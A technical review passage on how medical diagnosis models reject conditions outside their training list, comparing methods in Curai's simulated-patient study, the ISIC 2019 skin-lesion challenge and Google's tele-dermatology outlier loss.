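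## Diagnosis from symptoms: the 2019 comparison on simulated patients

In 2019, researchers at Curai, a California telehealth company, were training models to diagnose patients from symptoms reported online. They could either add more diseases to a model's list or train it to reject diseases not on the list. Kannan, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *The accuracy vs. coverage trade-off in patient-facing diagnosis models*, measured how the first option affected accuracy. They trained models on outpatient records from Stanford Health Care and always tested them on the same 39 diseases, while adding up to 100 more to the answers a model could give. For every ten diseases added, the share of patients whose true disease was among the model's top three answers fell by about one percentage point. Over the whole range, the share whose true disease came first fell from 49.6% to 33%.

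Prabhu, Kannan and colleagues examined the second option in *Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, published two months earlier. They compared three methods: a threshold on softmax confidence, a background class trained on extra conditions, and the entropic open-set loss, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly for patients with an extra condition. The input was a short list of facts about a patient, such as age, sex and symptoms.

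### How the simulator creates a patient

Prabhu and colleagues generated simulated patients from an expert system, a program that stores doctors' knowledge as explicit rules and scores. The system descends from Internist-1, a diagnostic program from the early 1980s, and its successor QMR (Quick Medical Reference). *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013) describes a version of QMR that covers 576 diseases and over 4,000 findings, and puts the work behind it at about 25 person-years. A finding is anything a doctor might note about a patient, such as a symptom, a test result or a past illness. Curai's version covered 830 diseases.

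Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from the experts*, explain how the system links findings to diseases. Doctors gave each link two scores from 1 to 5. The evoking strength is how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. A history of alcoholism has a high evoking strength for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease caused by drinking, while fever has a lower one because so many diseases cause it. The frequency is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Fever has a high frequency in alcoholic hepatitis, and leg swelling may have a low one. The simulator uses only the frequencies, in four steps:

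1. Pick a disease, then pick the patient's age group, sex and other background facts according to how common they are among people with that disease.
2. Go through the other findings, starting with the most frequent in that disease, and decide at random whether each is present. Frequent findings are more likely to be present.
3. Whenever a finding is present, remove any that cannot occur with it (a cough cannot be both dry and productive) and give priority to any that usually do, such as chills with fever.
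4. Stop after considering every finding in the knowledge base.

Prabhu and colleagues kept only background facts and five to eight symptoms per case, because a patient can supply these in a first online consultation. One simulated patient with tetanus is a middle-aged woman with a recent injury and sudden jaw pain, muscle spasms and muscle rigidity.

### Choosing the known, extra and unknown conditions

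The 160 known conditions were those the knowledge base marks as "very common", since a telehealth service would probably want to cover them. Prabhu and colleagues then looked for unknown conditions that a model would easily confuse with these. They averaged the simulated cases of each of the 830 diseases into a profile of 2,052 numbers, each the frequency of one item. They used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many numbers with fewer, to reduce each profile to 500 numbers while keeping 90% of the variation between diseases. For each known condition, they chose as an unknown the disease with the closest profile not already taken.

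This produced 160 near unknowns, some of them dangerous to miss. The closest match to actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by long sun exposure, was melanoma. Melancholia was paired with bipolar disorder, which can look the same until a doctor knows the patient's history over months or years.

The 160 extra conditions were a random sample of the remaining 510 diseases. None of them was among the unknown conditions, so a model could not score well just by recognising conditions it had trained on. But the closest relatives of the known conditions had all gone into the test set, so the extra conditions probably resembled the known ones less than the unknown conditions did. This may have made the extra conditions less useful for training.

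Each known condition had 1,000 simulated cases, 800 for training and validation and 200 for testing. Each extra condition had only about 100 cases, to imitate the shortage of data on less common diseases. The unknown conditions had 1,000 cases each, all for testing. The models were small neural networks with 100 hidden units. Prabhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random draws of extra conditions.

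### Results with all the data in one place

The table gives the correct classification rate (CCR) when the model wrongly accepts 10%, 20% or 30% of unknown cases.

| Method | CCR at 10% false acceptance | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 74.81% | 89.50% | 93.40% |
| Background class | 79.25% | 92.30% | 95.75% |
| Entropic loss | 75.21% | 90.75% | 94.70% |

The background class did best in every column. At 10% false acceptance, the entropic loss beat the softmax threshold by only 0.4 points, and its standard deviation across draws was 1.0, so the two were effectively tied. At 20% and 30%, its lead was about 1.3 points and the results varied much less. Prabhu and colleagues also tried the Objectosphere loss and found no improvement over the entropic loss.

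Suppose 1,000 patients use the symptom checker and 200 of them have a condition outside its list. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, it would misdiagnose 20 of those 200 with any of the three methods. Among the other 800, it would correctly diagnose about 634 with the background class, 602 with the entropic loss and 598 with the softmax threshold. The next table extends this to the looser thresholds and to a service where half of the patients have unlisted conditions.

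| Patients out of scope | False acceptance rate | Out-of-scope patients misdiagnosed | Correct diagnoses, background class | Correct diagnoses, softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 10% | 20 | 634 | 598 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 40 | 738 | 716 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 30% | 60 | 766 | 747 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 396 | 374 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 20% | 100 | 462 | 448 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 30% | 150 | 479 | 467 |

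The company's choice of threshold matters more here than its choice of method. With 200 patients out of scope, switching from the softmax threshold to the background class adds 36 correct diagnoses at the strictest setting. Keeping the background class and loosening the setting from 10% to 20% adds 104 correct diagnoses but also 20 misdiagnoses. Loosening it again to 30% adds only 28 correct diagnoses and another 20 misdiagnoses. With 500 patients out of scope, even the first loosening is a much worse trade-off, adding about 65 correct diagnoses and 50 misdiagnoses.

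In practice, a company would have no unknown cases to test on, so it couldn't set the threshold this precisely. If it instead chose the threshold that accepts 10% of the extra cases, the model would probably accept more than 10% of unknown cases, because it was trained on the extra cases but not on the unknown ones.

### Why the background class may have beaten the entropic loss

Dhamija and colleagues had ranked the two methods in the opposite order on handwritten digits, but found them nearly level on photographs. Prabhu and colleagues caution that the tasks are too different to compare directly. Guha Roy and colleagues later got the same ranking as Prabhu and colleagues on photographs of skin conditions.

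A possible explanation comes from van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. They trained image classifiers on hundreds of thousands of photographs using Objectosphere, outlier exposure (a close relative of the entropic loss) and a background class. The first two methods weaken the network's response to extra classes. When the extra classes resembled some of the known ones, training also weakened the response to those known classes, and the models did badly on them, a problem they call magnitude collapse. A background class avoids this because the network can respond strongly to an extra case through the additional output without raising the score of any known class.

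The same thing could happen with symptoms. Suppose influenza is a known condition and several of the extra conditions are infections that also cause fever and aching muscles. Training the model to respond weakly to those infections might make it respond weakly to influenza too, and so reject many influenza patients. A model with a background class would instead learn which combinations of symptoms make influenza less likely.

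This is only a hypothesis about the Curai models, because Prabhu and colleagues did not report how strongly their networks responded to each condition. The entropic loss's results varied more between draws at 10% false acceptance, which fits the hypothesis because it suggests that they depended on which extra conditions the model got. But three draws are weak evidence, and the extra conditions were diseases chosen at random rather than for their similarity. The image evidence is also mixed, since Bisgin and colleagues had found that the entropic loss worked slightly better than a background class.

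### Combining models from four sites

The first experiment assumes that one company can hold all the training data. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing patient records, and no single hospital sees every disease. Prabhu and colleagues point out that hospitals in tropical countries see far more malaria cases than most others. Their second experiment therefore divided the 160 known conditions among four simulated sites, such as a hospital, a clinic and a specialist laboratory. Each site also had its own extra conditions and trained its own model. In the main version, half of the known conditions occurred at more than one site.

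The naive ensemble combines the four models by taking whichever diagnosis has the highest confidence. If the models have background classes, it averages their confidence in "none of the above". This method can fail because most of the models may not have been trained on a patient's disease, even if it is one of the 160. Malaria, for example, may be in one site's training data but missing from the other three sites' data, and a confident wrong diagnosis from any of those three models can override the right one.

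The learned combination adds a small network, the combiner, which uses the patient's symptoms to weight each raw score from each of the four models. A final layer then produces the diagnosis from the weighted scores. Training the combiner requires a small set of cases in one place, which could be anonymised records from the sites or cases written by doctors. Developers can train it with any of the three methods, whichever one the sites used for their own models.

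| Combination | Training of the site models | Training of the combiner | CCR at 10% false acceptance | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ordinary | None | No figure | 86.10% | 89.64% |
| Naive | Background class | None | 74.25% | 88.38% | 91.07% |
| Naive | Entropic loss | None | 67.49% | 84.44% | 88.30% |
| Learned | Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.90% | 87.93% | 92.16% |
| Learned | Ordinary | Background class | 72.83% | 87.20% | 91.49% |
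| Learned | Ordinary | Entropic loss | 76.23% | 89.00% | 92.67% |
| Learned | Background class | Entropic loss | 77.26% | 89.90% | 92.10% |
| Learned | Entropic loss | Entropic loss | 74.51% | 88.31% | 91.51% |
| One model on pooled data | Background class | None | 79.75% | 92.54% | 95.79% |

At 10% false acceptance, the best combination used background classes at the sites and the entropic loss in the combiner. Its CCR was 77.26%, 2.5 points below that of a model trained on all the data in one place. For 800 patients with known conditions, this means about 618 correct diagnoses instead of 638. The combination did better than the first experiment's pooled model without extra conditions (74.81%), so the extra conditions more than made up for dividing the data at this strict setting, but not at 30%.

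The figure for the naive combination of ordinary models is probably missing because the method failed. Bisgin and colleagues explain that when many cases get a confidence of 1, to any reasonable precision, no threshold can separate them, and low false acceptance rates cannot be reached. Prabhu and colleagues describe the scores of their own models as "highly peaky", and their curves begin at different false acceptance rates. If more than 10% of unknown patients got a confidence of practically 100% from at least one of the four sites, the ensemble could not operate at a 10% false acceptance rate.

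Prabhu and colleagues also varied how many known conditions the sites shared. The best combination had a CCR of 75.69% when every known condition occurred at only one site and 77.03% when all of them occurred at more than one. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

### What kinds of mistakes the models made

In one run of the best combination, again at 10% false acceptance, the ensemble failed to correctly diagnose 24.01% of patients with known conditions. It misdiagnosed 0.47% and rejected the other 23.54%, who would go to a clinician even though the software covers their conditions.

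The first choice was probably right for at least 160 of those 235 rejected patients, because the same combination diagnosed 92% of known cases correctly at the loosest setting, compared with 76% in this run. The model would have misdiagnosed most of the others, so those rejections were useful.

Prabhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern for the other methods. If it holds for the single model with a background class, then among 1,000 patients with 200 out of scope, that model would diagnose about 657, and 96% of those diagnoses would be right. It would reject about 343 patients, including 180 with a condition outside the list. With 500 out of scope, 88% of its diagnoses would be right. In both cases, almost all of the wrong diagnoses would go to patients with conditions outside the list.

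For example, the ensemble with no training on extra conditions diagnosed the woman with tetanus as having whiplash, with 95% confidence. Three ensembles that had trained on extra conditions rejected her case.

A second simulated patient was a newborn boy with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little hormone. His findings included "adrenal insufficiency", which is close to the name of the disease. Even so, the ensemble without extra conditions and the one with a background class in the combiner both diagnosed viral pneumonia with 99% confidence. The two ensembles with the entropic loss in the combiner rejected the case.

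As with the wrinkled skin of early lymphoma, the network may never have learned to use this finding. Each possible finding is a separate input, set to 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is not. If none of the known conditions involves adrenal insufficiency, that input is 0 for every training patient, and training never adjusts its weights. The model then has to diagnose the boy using only his age, weakness, poor appetite and change in skin colour.

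The third patient was an adolescent girl with alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that makes hair fall out in patches. She also had eczema. Three of the four ensembles, including the one with the highest CCR, diagnosed ringworm of the scalp with over 90% confidence. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the hair loss and focused on the eczema. But scalp ringworm also causes patchy hair loss, so the models may have used that symptom and still been wrong. A doctor could check for ringworm by examining the scalp or sending a sample to a laboratory, but the models had only a list of symptoms.

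Three of the four ensembles wrongly rejected a boy with impetigo, a common skin infection and one of the known conditions. Only the best ensemble diagnosed him correctly. All four misdiagnosed another patient's atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, as atrial fibrillation with at least 99.7% confidence, even though his findings included a history of atrial flutter. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject him would also reject nearly every other patient.

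### Whether training on extra conditions consistently helps

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that models trained on extra conditions consistently outperform those that are not. This holds in the first experiment, apart from the near tie at 10% false acceptance, but the second experiment has several exceptions.

In the naive combination, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training at both settings where they can be compared, by 1.7 and 1.3 points. In the learned combination, adding a background class to the combiner lowered the CCR by about one point or less, whether the sites shared none, half or all of their known conditions. At 30% false acceptance, only one of the four learned combinations that used extra conditions beat the one that did not. Across the second experiment, extra conditions went with a lower CCR than ordinary training in 7 of the 16 available comparisons.

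The benefit was clearest at 10% false acceptance, where the naive combination of ordinary models produced no figure and the best learned combination gained more than three points. A company has good reason to collect extra cases if it can tolerate few misdiagnosed unknown conditions, but less reason if it would accept a false acceptance rate of 30%.

The comparison also mixes the effect of a method with the effect of its training data. The models with a background class or the entropic loss were trained on about 16,000 cases of extra conditions that the softmax threshold model was not trained on. So the 4.4-point advantage of the background class in the first experiment is evidence that extra cases help, but not that a background class is the best way to use them. Prabhu and colleagues did not test an obvious alternative, an ordinary classifier trained on the same data with 320 outputs, one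 for each known or extra condition, that rejects a patient whenever it predicts an extra condition.

Prabhu and colleagues also did not test scores that preserve the overall level of the network's raw outputs, such as the maximum logit. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that such scores improved both ordinary image classifiers and those with a background class. Changing the score would have required no additional data, and it might have helped with the patients who got a softmax confidence of almost 100%.

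### From simulated patients to real records

Prabhu and colleagues list their use of simulated patients as a limitation. One simulator generated both the training and the test cases, so the test patients had symptoms at the same frequencies the models had learned. Each patient also had a single disease, while real patients often have several. Few patients could report some of the listed symptoms. For example, the atrial flutter case includes supraventricular tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat that doctors identify with an electrocardiogram.

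Even the closed-set task is much harder on real records. When Kannan and colleagues tested their models on Stanford records from a later period, the best model, which covered only 39 diseases, ranked the right one first for 56% of patients and in the top three for 82%. The CCR cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, so no rejection method could bring that model's CCR near the 79% that the background class reached on simulated patients with 160 diseases. Some of the gap may come from errors in the records, which doctors and hospitals write partly for billing.

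Ravuri and colleagues had seen a similar fall in accuracy. Their network diagnosed 92% of simulated patients correctly but only 63% of real intensive-care patients with seven diseases added from hospital notes. They blamed the way they had extracted diagnoses from the notes, because accuracy rose to 99% when they used only two diseases with cleaner labels. Those two diseases, premature birth and bleeding around the brain, are also easy to tell apart.

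Prabhu and colleagues also did not model distribution shift, meaning differences between the patients a model is trained on and those it is later used on, or between sites. Ravuri and colleagues found that such a shift can greatly reduce accuracy even within the simulator. A network trained on cases with laboratory results was right 99% of the time on similar cases, but only 58% of the time on cases without them. A symptom checker could lose accuracy in the same way if its users described their symptoms less fully than the simulator does.

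Two studies have tested how well software can recognise unfamiliar patients in real intensive-care records. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 detection methods on tens of thousands of patients. The best methods almost perfectly separated patients in one database from those in another. When the unfamiliar patients came from the same database but differed in age, every method did little better than guessing. Because the unfamiliar patients were defined by database or age and not by disease, these results don't show how well the methods would detect a condition the model was never trained on.

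In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) tested detection on a disease that really was new, COVID-19. They fitted several models of ordinary patients to records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam, then tested whether the models would flag patients with COVID-19. Three had an AUROC above 0.70, and a fourth, a normalising flow, had an AUROC above 0.90. These results are encouraging, but the COVID-19 records came from a separate data collection, so the models may have picked up differences in record-keeping as well as in the patients. Intensive-care records also contain far more information than the five to eight symptoms in the Curai experiment.

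### Later work across several hospitals

Most later work on unknown conditions across several hospitals has used federated learning, in which sites exchange model parameters but keep their patient data. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2023) present *FedOSS* as the first attempt to combine institutions for open-set recognition in medicine, although Prabhu and colleagues had combined site models four years earlier. *FedOSS* differs from the earlier set-up in that every site works with the same list of known classes, in different proportions, and a central server averages the sites' networks into one.

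*FedOSS* makes artificial unknown cases from known ones, so it needs no extra conditions. Each site trains its own version of the network's last layer and shares it with the others. With 16 sites, an image that all 16 versions classify correctly is typical of its class, while one that only 12 classify correctly probably lies near the edge of the class. The system changes the features of these borderline images step by step, in the direction that most increases the classification error, until they cross the edge. It then labels the results "unknown" and trains an additional output on them, much like a background class.

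To get more variety, the sites also send the server the averages and covariances of their artificial cases. The server merges these into one distribution per known class, and each site draws more artificial cases from the outer regions of these distributions.

Zhu and colleagues tested *FedOSS* on endoscopy images of the digestive tract, using six known classes. With three unknown classes, it rejected 83% of unknown images, while an ordinary softmax classifier rejected 3%. With nine unknown classes, the figures were 66% and 9%. This contrast exaggerates the benefit, because the softmax classifier's threshold was so low that it rejected hardly anything. A stricter threshold would have rejected more unknown images but also more known ones, and Zhu and colleagues do not compare the methods at equal false acceptance rates. *FedOSS* scored about two to three points higher than the strongest competing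 methods on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Some of the classes were parts of the digestive tract, not diseases.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when images differ systematically between hospitals. The sites' classifiers might then disagree about an image because of the equipment that took it, and the system would wrongly treat a typical case as borderline. Prabhu and colleagues had left out this same kind of shift between sites.

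Dueñas Gaviria and Albarqouni (2026), in *FIDAL*, work with data that do differ in this way, including mammograms from four types of scanner. Their system chooses which images from each hospital an expert should label and tries to screen out unsuitable ones. It sent experts fewer unsuitable images than other methods of similar accuracy did, which saved an estimated 7 to 29 hours of reading on the mammograms. But the unsuitable images were blurred tissue slides, ordinary photographs mixed in with magnified images of skin, and mammograms showing implants or skin markers, and none of the tests involved a disease missing from the list.

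## Skin-lesion images: the 2019 ISIC challenge with an untrained category

Prabhu and colleagues simulated their patients and chose the unknown conditions themselves. Also in 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which maintains a public archive of skin images, ran a competition that used images of real patients and gave entrants no examples of the unknown conditions. The images came from dermoscopy, in which a doctor views a lesion through a magnifying lens that removes reflections from the skin's surface.

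ISIC (2019) supplied 25,331 training images of eight conditions. Three are cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), one can turn into cancer (actinic keratosis), and four are benign (moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions). The test set had 8,238 images and a ninth category, "none of the others", for conditions absent from the training data. Ma, Han and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, count 2,047 images in this category, about a quarter of the test set.

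Sixty-four teams submitted 129 algorithms that used the images alone. In a second task, 16 teams submitted 40 algorithms that also used the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body.

### How often the algorithms recognised an unknown lesion

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the competition entries in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. The top 25 algorithms put an average of 11% of the unknown images in the right category, a false acceptance rate of 89%. The winning algorithm put only 1.6% of them there.

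Combalia and colleagues point out that random guessing among nine categories would also get about 11% right. This comparison is slightly unfair to the algorithms, because random guessing would reject 11% of the known cases too. The top 25 algorithms rejected only 2% of moles and 8% of squamous cell carcinomas, with the other known conditions in between. They could somewhat distinguish unknown lesions from known ones, but far too poorly to be useful in a clinic.

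The unknown category consisted mainly of scars and benign inflammatory conditions such as eczema and psoriasis, but also included infections, benign growths and normal variations in skin colour. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47% of these images as cancer: 32% as basal cell carcinoma, 8% as melanoma and 7% as squamous cell carcinoma. They labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues suggest that colour caused these errors, since basal cell carcinomas and most of the unknown lesions are pink. Normal variations in skin colour, which include dark patches, were more often labelled as melanoma (31%).

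This mistake is the reverse of the one in the earlier example, where a model labels a lymphoma as eczema. If a clinic had acted on the algorithms' diagnoses, nearly half of the patients with unknown lesions might have had a biopsy for cancer. But because the unknown lesions were mostly benign, we can't learn much from the results about how often such algorithms would miss a rare cancer.

### What the teams tried

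The winning team, from Hamburg, added a background class to its training data. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team used a web search to collect 353 images of healthy skin and of warts, cysts, angiomas and other benign changes. The team hoped this broad mixture would teach the model to put anything outside the eight known conditions in the ninth category.

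Other teams used only the known conditions. Some built eight-category models that allowed an image to belong to none of the categories. Others measured the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when the model spreads them evenly, and treated high-entropy images as unknown. The titles of entries on the ISIC leaderboard also mention a "hierarchical approach to select outliers" (fourth place), an open-set method that uses the centre of each class (eighth) and a threshold (sixteenth). The title of the second-placed entry names only the networks it combined, though it may leave out part of the method. The top three algorithms recognised only about 1% of the unknown lesions in the images that Combalia and colleagues also showed to dermatologists.

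### Why the winner's extra images did not help

The web images had little in common with the hidden category. Gessert and colleagues did not list scars, eczema or psoriasis, which made up much of the test. They did list angiomas, benign growths of blood vessels that therefore overlap with vascular lesions, one of the known conditions. Bisgin and colleagues later found the same weakness in experiments with images of animals and vehicles, where a network trained on extra classes mostly learned to reject those classes.

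The model may also have learned to recognise where an image came from. In the second task, the web images lacked the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion, so a model could identify the background class from the missing information alone. Gessert and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding each item for a random 10% of training cases, but concluded that their models had apparently learned the shortcut anyway. The AUROC for unknown lesions was 0.775 with images alone and 0.612 when age, sex and lesion position were added. Differences in lighting or cropping between web and hospital images could create a similar shortcut in the image-only task, although the team did not test this.

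An AUROC of 0.775 is much better than guessing, but the model recognised almost no unknown images because it rejected an image only if the background class had the highest probability of all nine categories. Unknown images usually got a higher background probability than known ones, but the model nearly always gave one of the known conditions a higher probability still. A separate, lower threshold on the background probability would have caught more unknown lesions, but it would also have rejected more known ones.

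### What the score rewarded

ISIC ranked the teams and awarded the prizes by balanced accuracy. For each category, this takes the share of images that the algorithm labels correctly, called recall, and then averages the nine results:

score = (recall on known condition 1 + … + recall on known condition 8 + recall on the unknown category) / 9

An algorithm that never rejected an image could therefore score up to 8/9, or 89%. The winning algorithm scored 63.6% with a recall of 1.6% on the unknown category, so its recall on the known conditions must have averaged about 71%. If it had recognised no unknown images, it would have scored 63.4%, still ahead of the runner-up's 60.7%.

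The background class may even have lowered the winner's score. In the team's own tests, one network had an average recall of 66.7% on the known conditions without a background class and 65.8% with one. This difference is smaller than the variation between test runs, so it may be due to chance. If it was real and applied to the whole system, the background class took about 0.8 points off the score and added 0.2. The team could measure only the loss, because it had no images from the hidden category and did not trust its web images to represent it.

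Good rejection could still have won the competition. The runner-up would have tied with the winner if it had recognised another 26% of the unknown images without losing accuracy on the known ones. But a stricter threshold usually loses some known cases, and eight of the nine equally weighted categories in the score are known conditions. Suppose a threshold recognises another 40% of the unknown images but lowers recall on each known condition by 5 points. The score would stay the same, because the 40-point gain in one category cancels the 5-point losses in the other eight, even though the algorithm would recognise about 819 more unknown images and lose only about 310 correct diagnoses.

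Averaging over categories is meant to stop teams from winning just by recognising moles, the most common condition, but it gives individual images very different weights. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, a study from November 2026, counts only 91 dermatofibromas in the test set. By that count, one correctly labelled dermatofibroma was worth as much as 22 correctly rejected unknown images.

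In *Learning a Meta Ensemble Technique for Skin Lesion Classification* (2020), Bagchi, Banerjee and Bathula report a balanced accuracy of 59.1% without detecting unknown lesions. If they calculated this over the same nine categories, it would have placed fourth in the competition, which suggests that a team could have ranked near the top without rejecting any images.

The averaging also makes the effect of unknown conditions look small in the published results. Across all entries, median balanced accuracy on images from the Barcelona hospital was 49% for the known conditions alone and 42% with the unknown category included. The median on images from the Vienna dataset, which were of more uniform quality, was 68%. By this measure, the change of image source lowered accuracy more than the unknown conditions did. But the unknown category is only one of nine in the average, so even an algorithm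 that recognised no unknown images would fall only from 49% to about 44%.

### Dermatologists on the same images

Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 experienced dermatologists to choose among the same nine categories. The dermatologists first practised on training images, then gave 2,460 ratings on 1,269 test images. The table compares the average share of images they labelled correctly with the algorithms' results.

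| Category | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
| Unknown | 26% | 6% | 1% |

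The dermatologists' advantage over the top three algorithms was largest in the unknown category. Those algorithms were better than the average algorithm at diagnosing every known condition except moles, where they tied, but worse at recognising unknown conditions. This is a reason not to choose a diagnosis model by its closed-set accuracy, and it contrasts with Vaze and colleagues' finding that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at rejecting unknown classes. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Vaze and colleagues measured AUROC.

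The dermatologists also did badly, recognising only 26% of the unknown lesions and giving the rest one of the eight known diagnoses. This may be partly because they saw only a still image. In a clinic, a doctor who suspects that a pink mark is a scar can ask the patient about an old injury. The 26% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well dermatologists would recognise such lesions in practice.

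Diagnosis models have improved since 2019. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports on a study in which a newer model, PanDerm, correctly diagnosed 72.2% of cases from images alone, compared with 56.7% for an older type of network and 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy. These figures do not measure whether PanDerm would recognise that a condition was outside its list.

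### Later tests on ISIC images

Many later studies of the 2019 images leave out the unknown category. The November 2026 study that counted the dermatofibromas excluded all the unknown images because its model covers only the eight known conditions. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) also excluded images labelled unknown, describing them as "not suitable for classification".

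Other researchers have replaced the unknown lesions with images that are much easier to reject. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (2025) uses 6,191 ISIC test images as known cases, the number left after removing the 2,047 unknown lesions from the official test set. Its unknown cases are chest X-rays, head scans and everyday photographs, all of them far unknowns.

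Ma and colleagues kept the unknown lesions in one of their tests. Their model rejects an image when its softmax confidence is below 0.6. They report an accuracy of 70.2% and a balanced accuracy of 75.4% on the official test set, but no separate figure for the unknown category. For each category, their balanced accuracy averages recall with specificity, the share of images from other categories that the model correctly leaves out of that category. The challenge's measure uses only recall, so their result does not show that their model beat the 2019 winner. A model that never rejects an image has a recall of 0% on the unknown category but a specificity of 100%, so it gets 50% for that category under their measure and 0% under the challenge's.

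Ma and colleagues' accuracy figure is also hard to reconcile with their other results. On a separate set of images showing only known conditions, the same design diagnosed 48.5% correctly. At that rate, rejecting all 2,047 unknown images would still give an accuracy of only 61% on the official test set. They attribute the discrepancy partly to different random divisions of the data. They tested their improved model only on known conditions, so its gains are not evidence that it rejects unknown conditions better.

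A more demanding design hides some of the eight original conditions during training. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats moles, melanoma, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions as known, and the other four conditions as unknown. Two of those four are cancers, so the design can test whether a model rejects a cancer it was never trained to diagnose, which the official unknown category could not do well. But the four hidden conditions are all growths of the skin's outer layer, and none of the known ones grows from the same cells. Hiding melanoma while keeping moles would probably be a harder test, because both arise from pigment cells and can look very similar.

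## Skin photographs: detecting 65 conditions absent from training

Unlike the teams in the ISIC challenge, researchers at Google could train on real cases of rare skin conditions. In *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022), Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues used 14,427 tele-dermatology cases covering 225 conditions. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as known. They divided the other 199, all rarer and some with only one case, among training, validation and testing so that none appeared in more than one set.

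| Set | Known conditions | Known cases | Rare conditions | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Testing | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

The 68 rare conditions in the training set are the extra conditions, and the 65 in the test set are the unknown conditions. Known conditions had an average of 340 training cases each, and extra conditions had an average of 16.

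### Why the split is fair, and how it differs from a clinic

As with the simulated patients, a model can't do well on this test by memorising the rare conditions it trained on. The separate validation conditions let developers choose settings without looking at the test conditions. The unknown cases are real skin diseases from the same collection as the known ones, so a model can't detect them from differences between image sources.

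The test may still understate how well the model would reject rare conditions in use. A company deploying it could train it on all 199 rare conditions, so many patients with a rare condition would have one the model had already seen as an extra condition. These are easier to reject, as Bisgin and colleagues found in their dog-breed experiment.

The test could also be easier than clinical use because patients elsewhere may use different cameras, and some will send blurry pictures or pictures of the wrong thing. Unknown conditions make up 44% of the test cases, compared with about 20% of the cases such a service receives. This difference affects any measure that adds up errors over all patients, but not AUROC.

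### The hierarchical outlier loss

A background class puts all the extra conditions into one output. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each extra condition its own output, so their network has 26 outputs for known conditions and 68 for extra ones. The probability that a case is out of scope is the sum of the softmax probabilities of the extra conditions:

p(out) = p₂₇ + p₂₈ + … + p₉₄

and p(in) is 1 − p(out). In use, the model rejects a case when p(out) is above a threshold. Otherwise, it gives the most probable known diagnosis.

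For a training case whose true condition is y, the loss has two terms:

L = −ln p_y − λ ln p(group)

Here p(group) is p(in) if y is a known condition and p(out) if y is an extra one. The first term is the fine-grained loss, which is small when the network identifies the exact condition. The second is the coarse loss, which is small when the network puts the case in the right group, even if it gets the condition wrong. The weight λ sets how much the coarse loss counts.

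Suppose scabies and shingles are extra conditions, eczema is a known one, and the network gives each of two scabies photographs a 20% probability of scabies. It gives the first photograph a 60% probability of shingles and 20% of eczema, and the second a 10% probability of shingles and 70% of eczema. The fine-grained loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, for both photographs. But the second mistake is worse, because it could lead the model to diagnose a patient with scabies as having eczema. The coarse loss is therefore higher for the second photograph, at −ln 0.3, or 1.20, compared with −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for the first.

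The gradients show how the coarse loss changes training. For an extra case, the gradient with respect to the raw score of a known condition with probability p is (1 + λ)p, so the coarse loss pushes known conditions down harder. For a wrong extra condition with probability p, the gradient is

p × (1 + λ − λ / p(out))

With λ = 1, the gradient for shingles in the second photograph is 0.1 × (2 − 3.33), or −0.13. Training lowers the loss by moving scores against the gradient, so it raises the shingles score even though the patient has scabies. This happens because the extra conditions together have only 30% of the probability. In the first photograph, they have 80%, and the gradient for shingles is +0.45, so training lowers the shingles score.

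An alternative is to decide first whether a case is in scope and then name the condition. Roy and Ren report that this worked less well and suggest that the first decision could be a bottleneck for the second.

### Why adding up the outlier probabilities works

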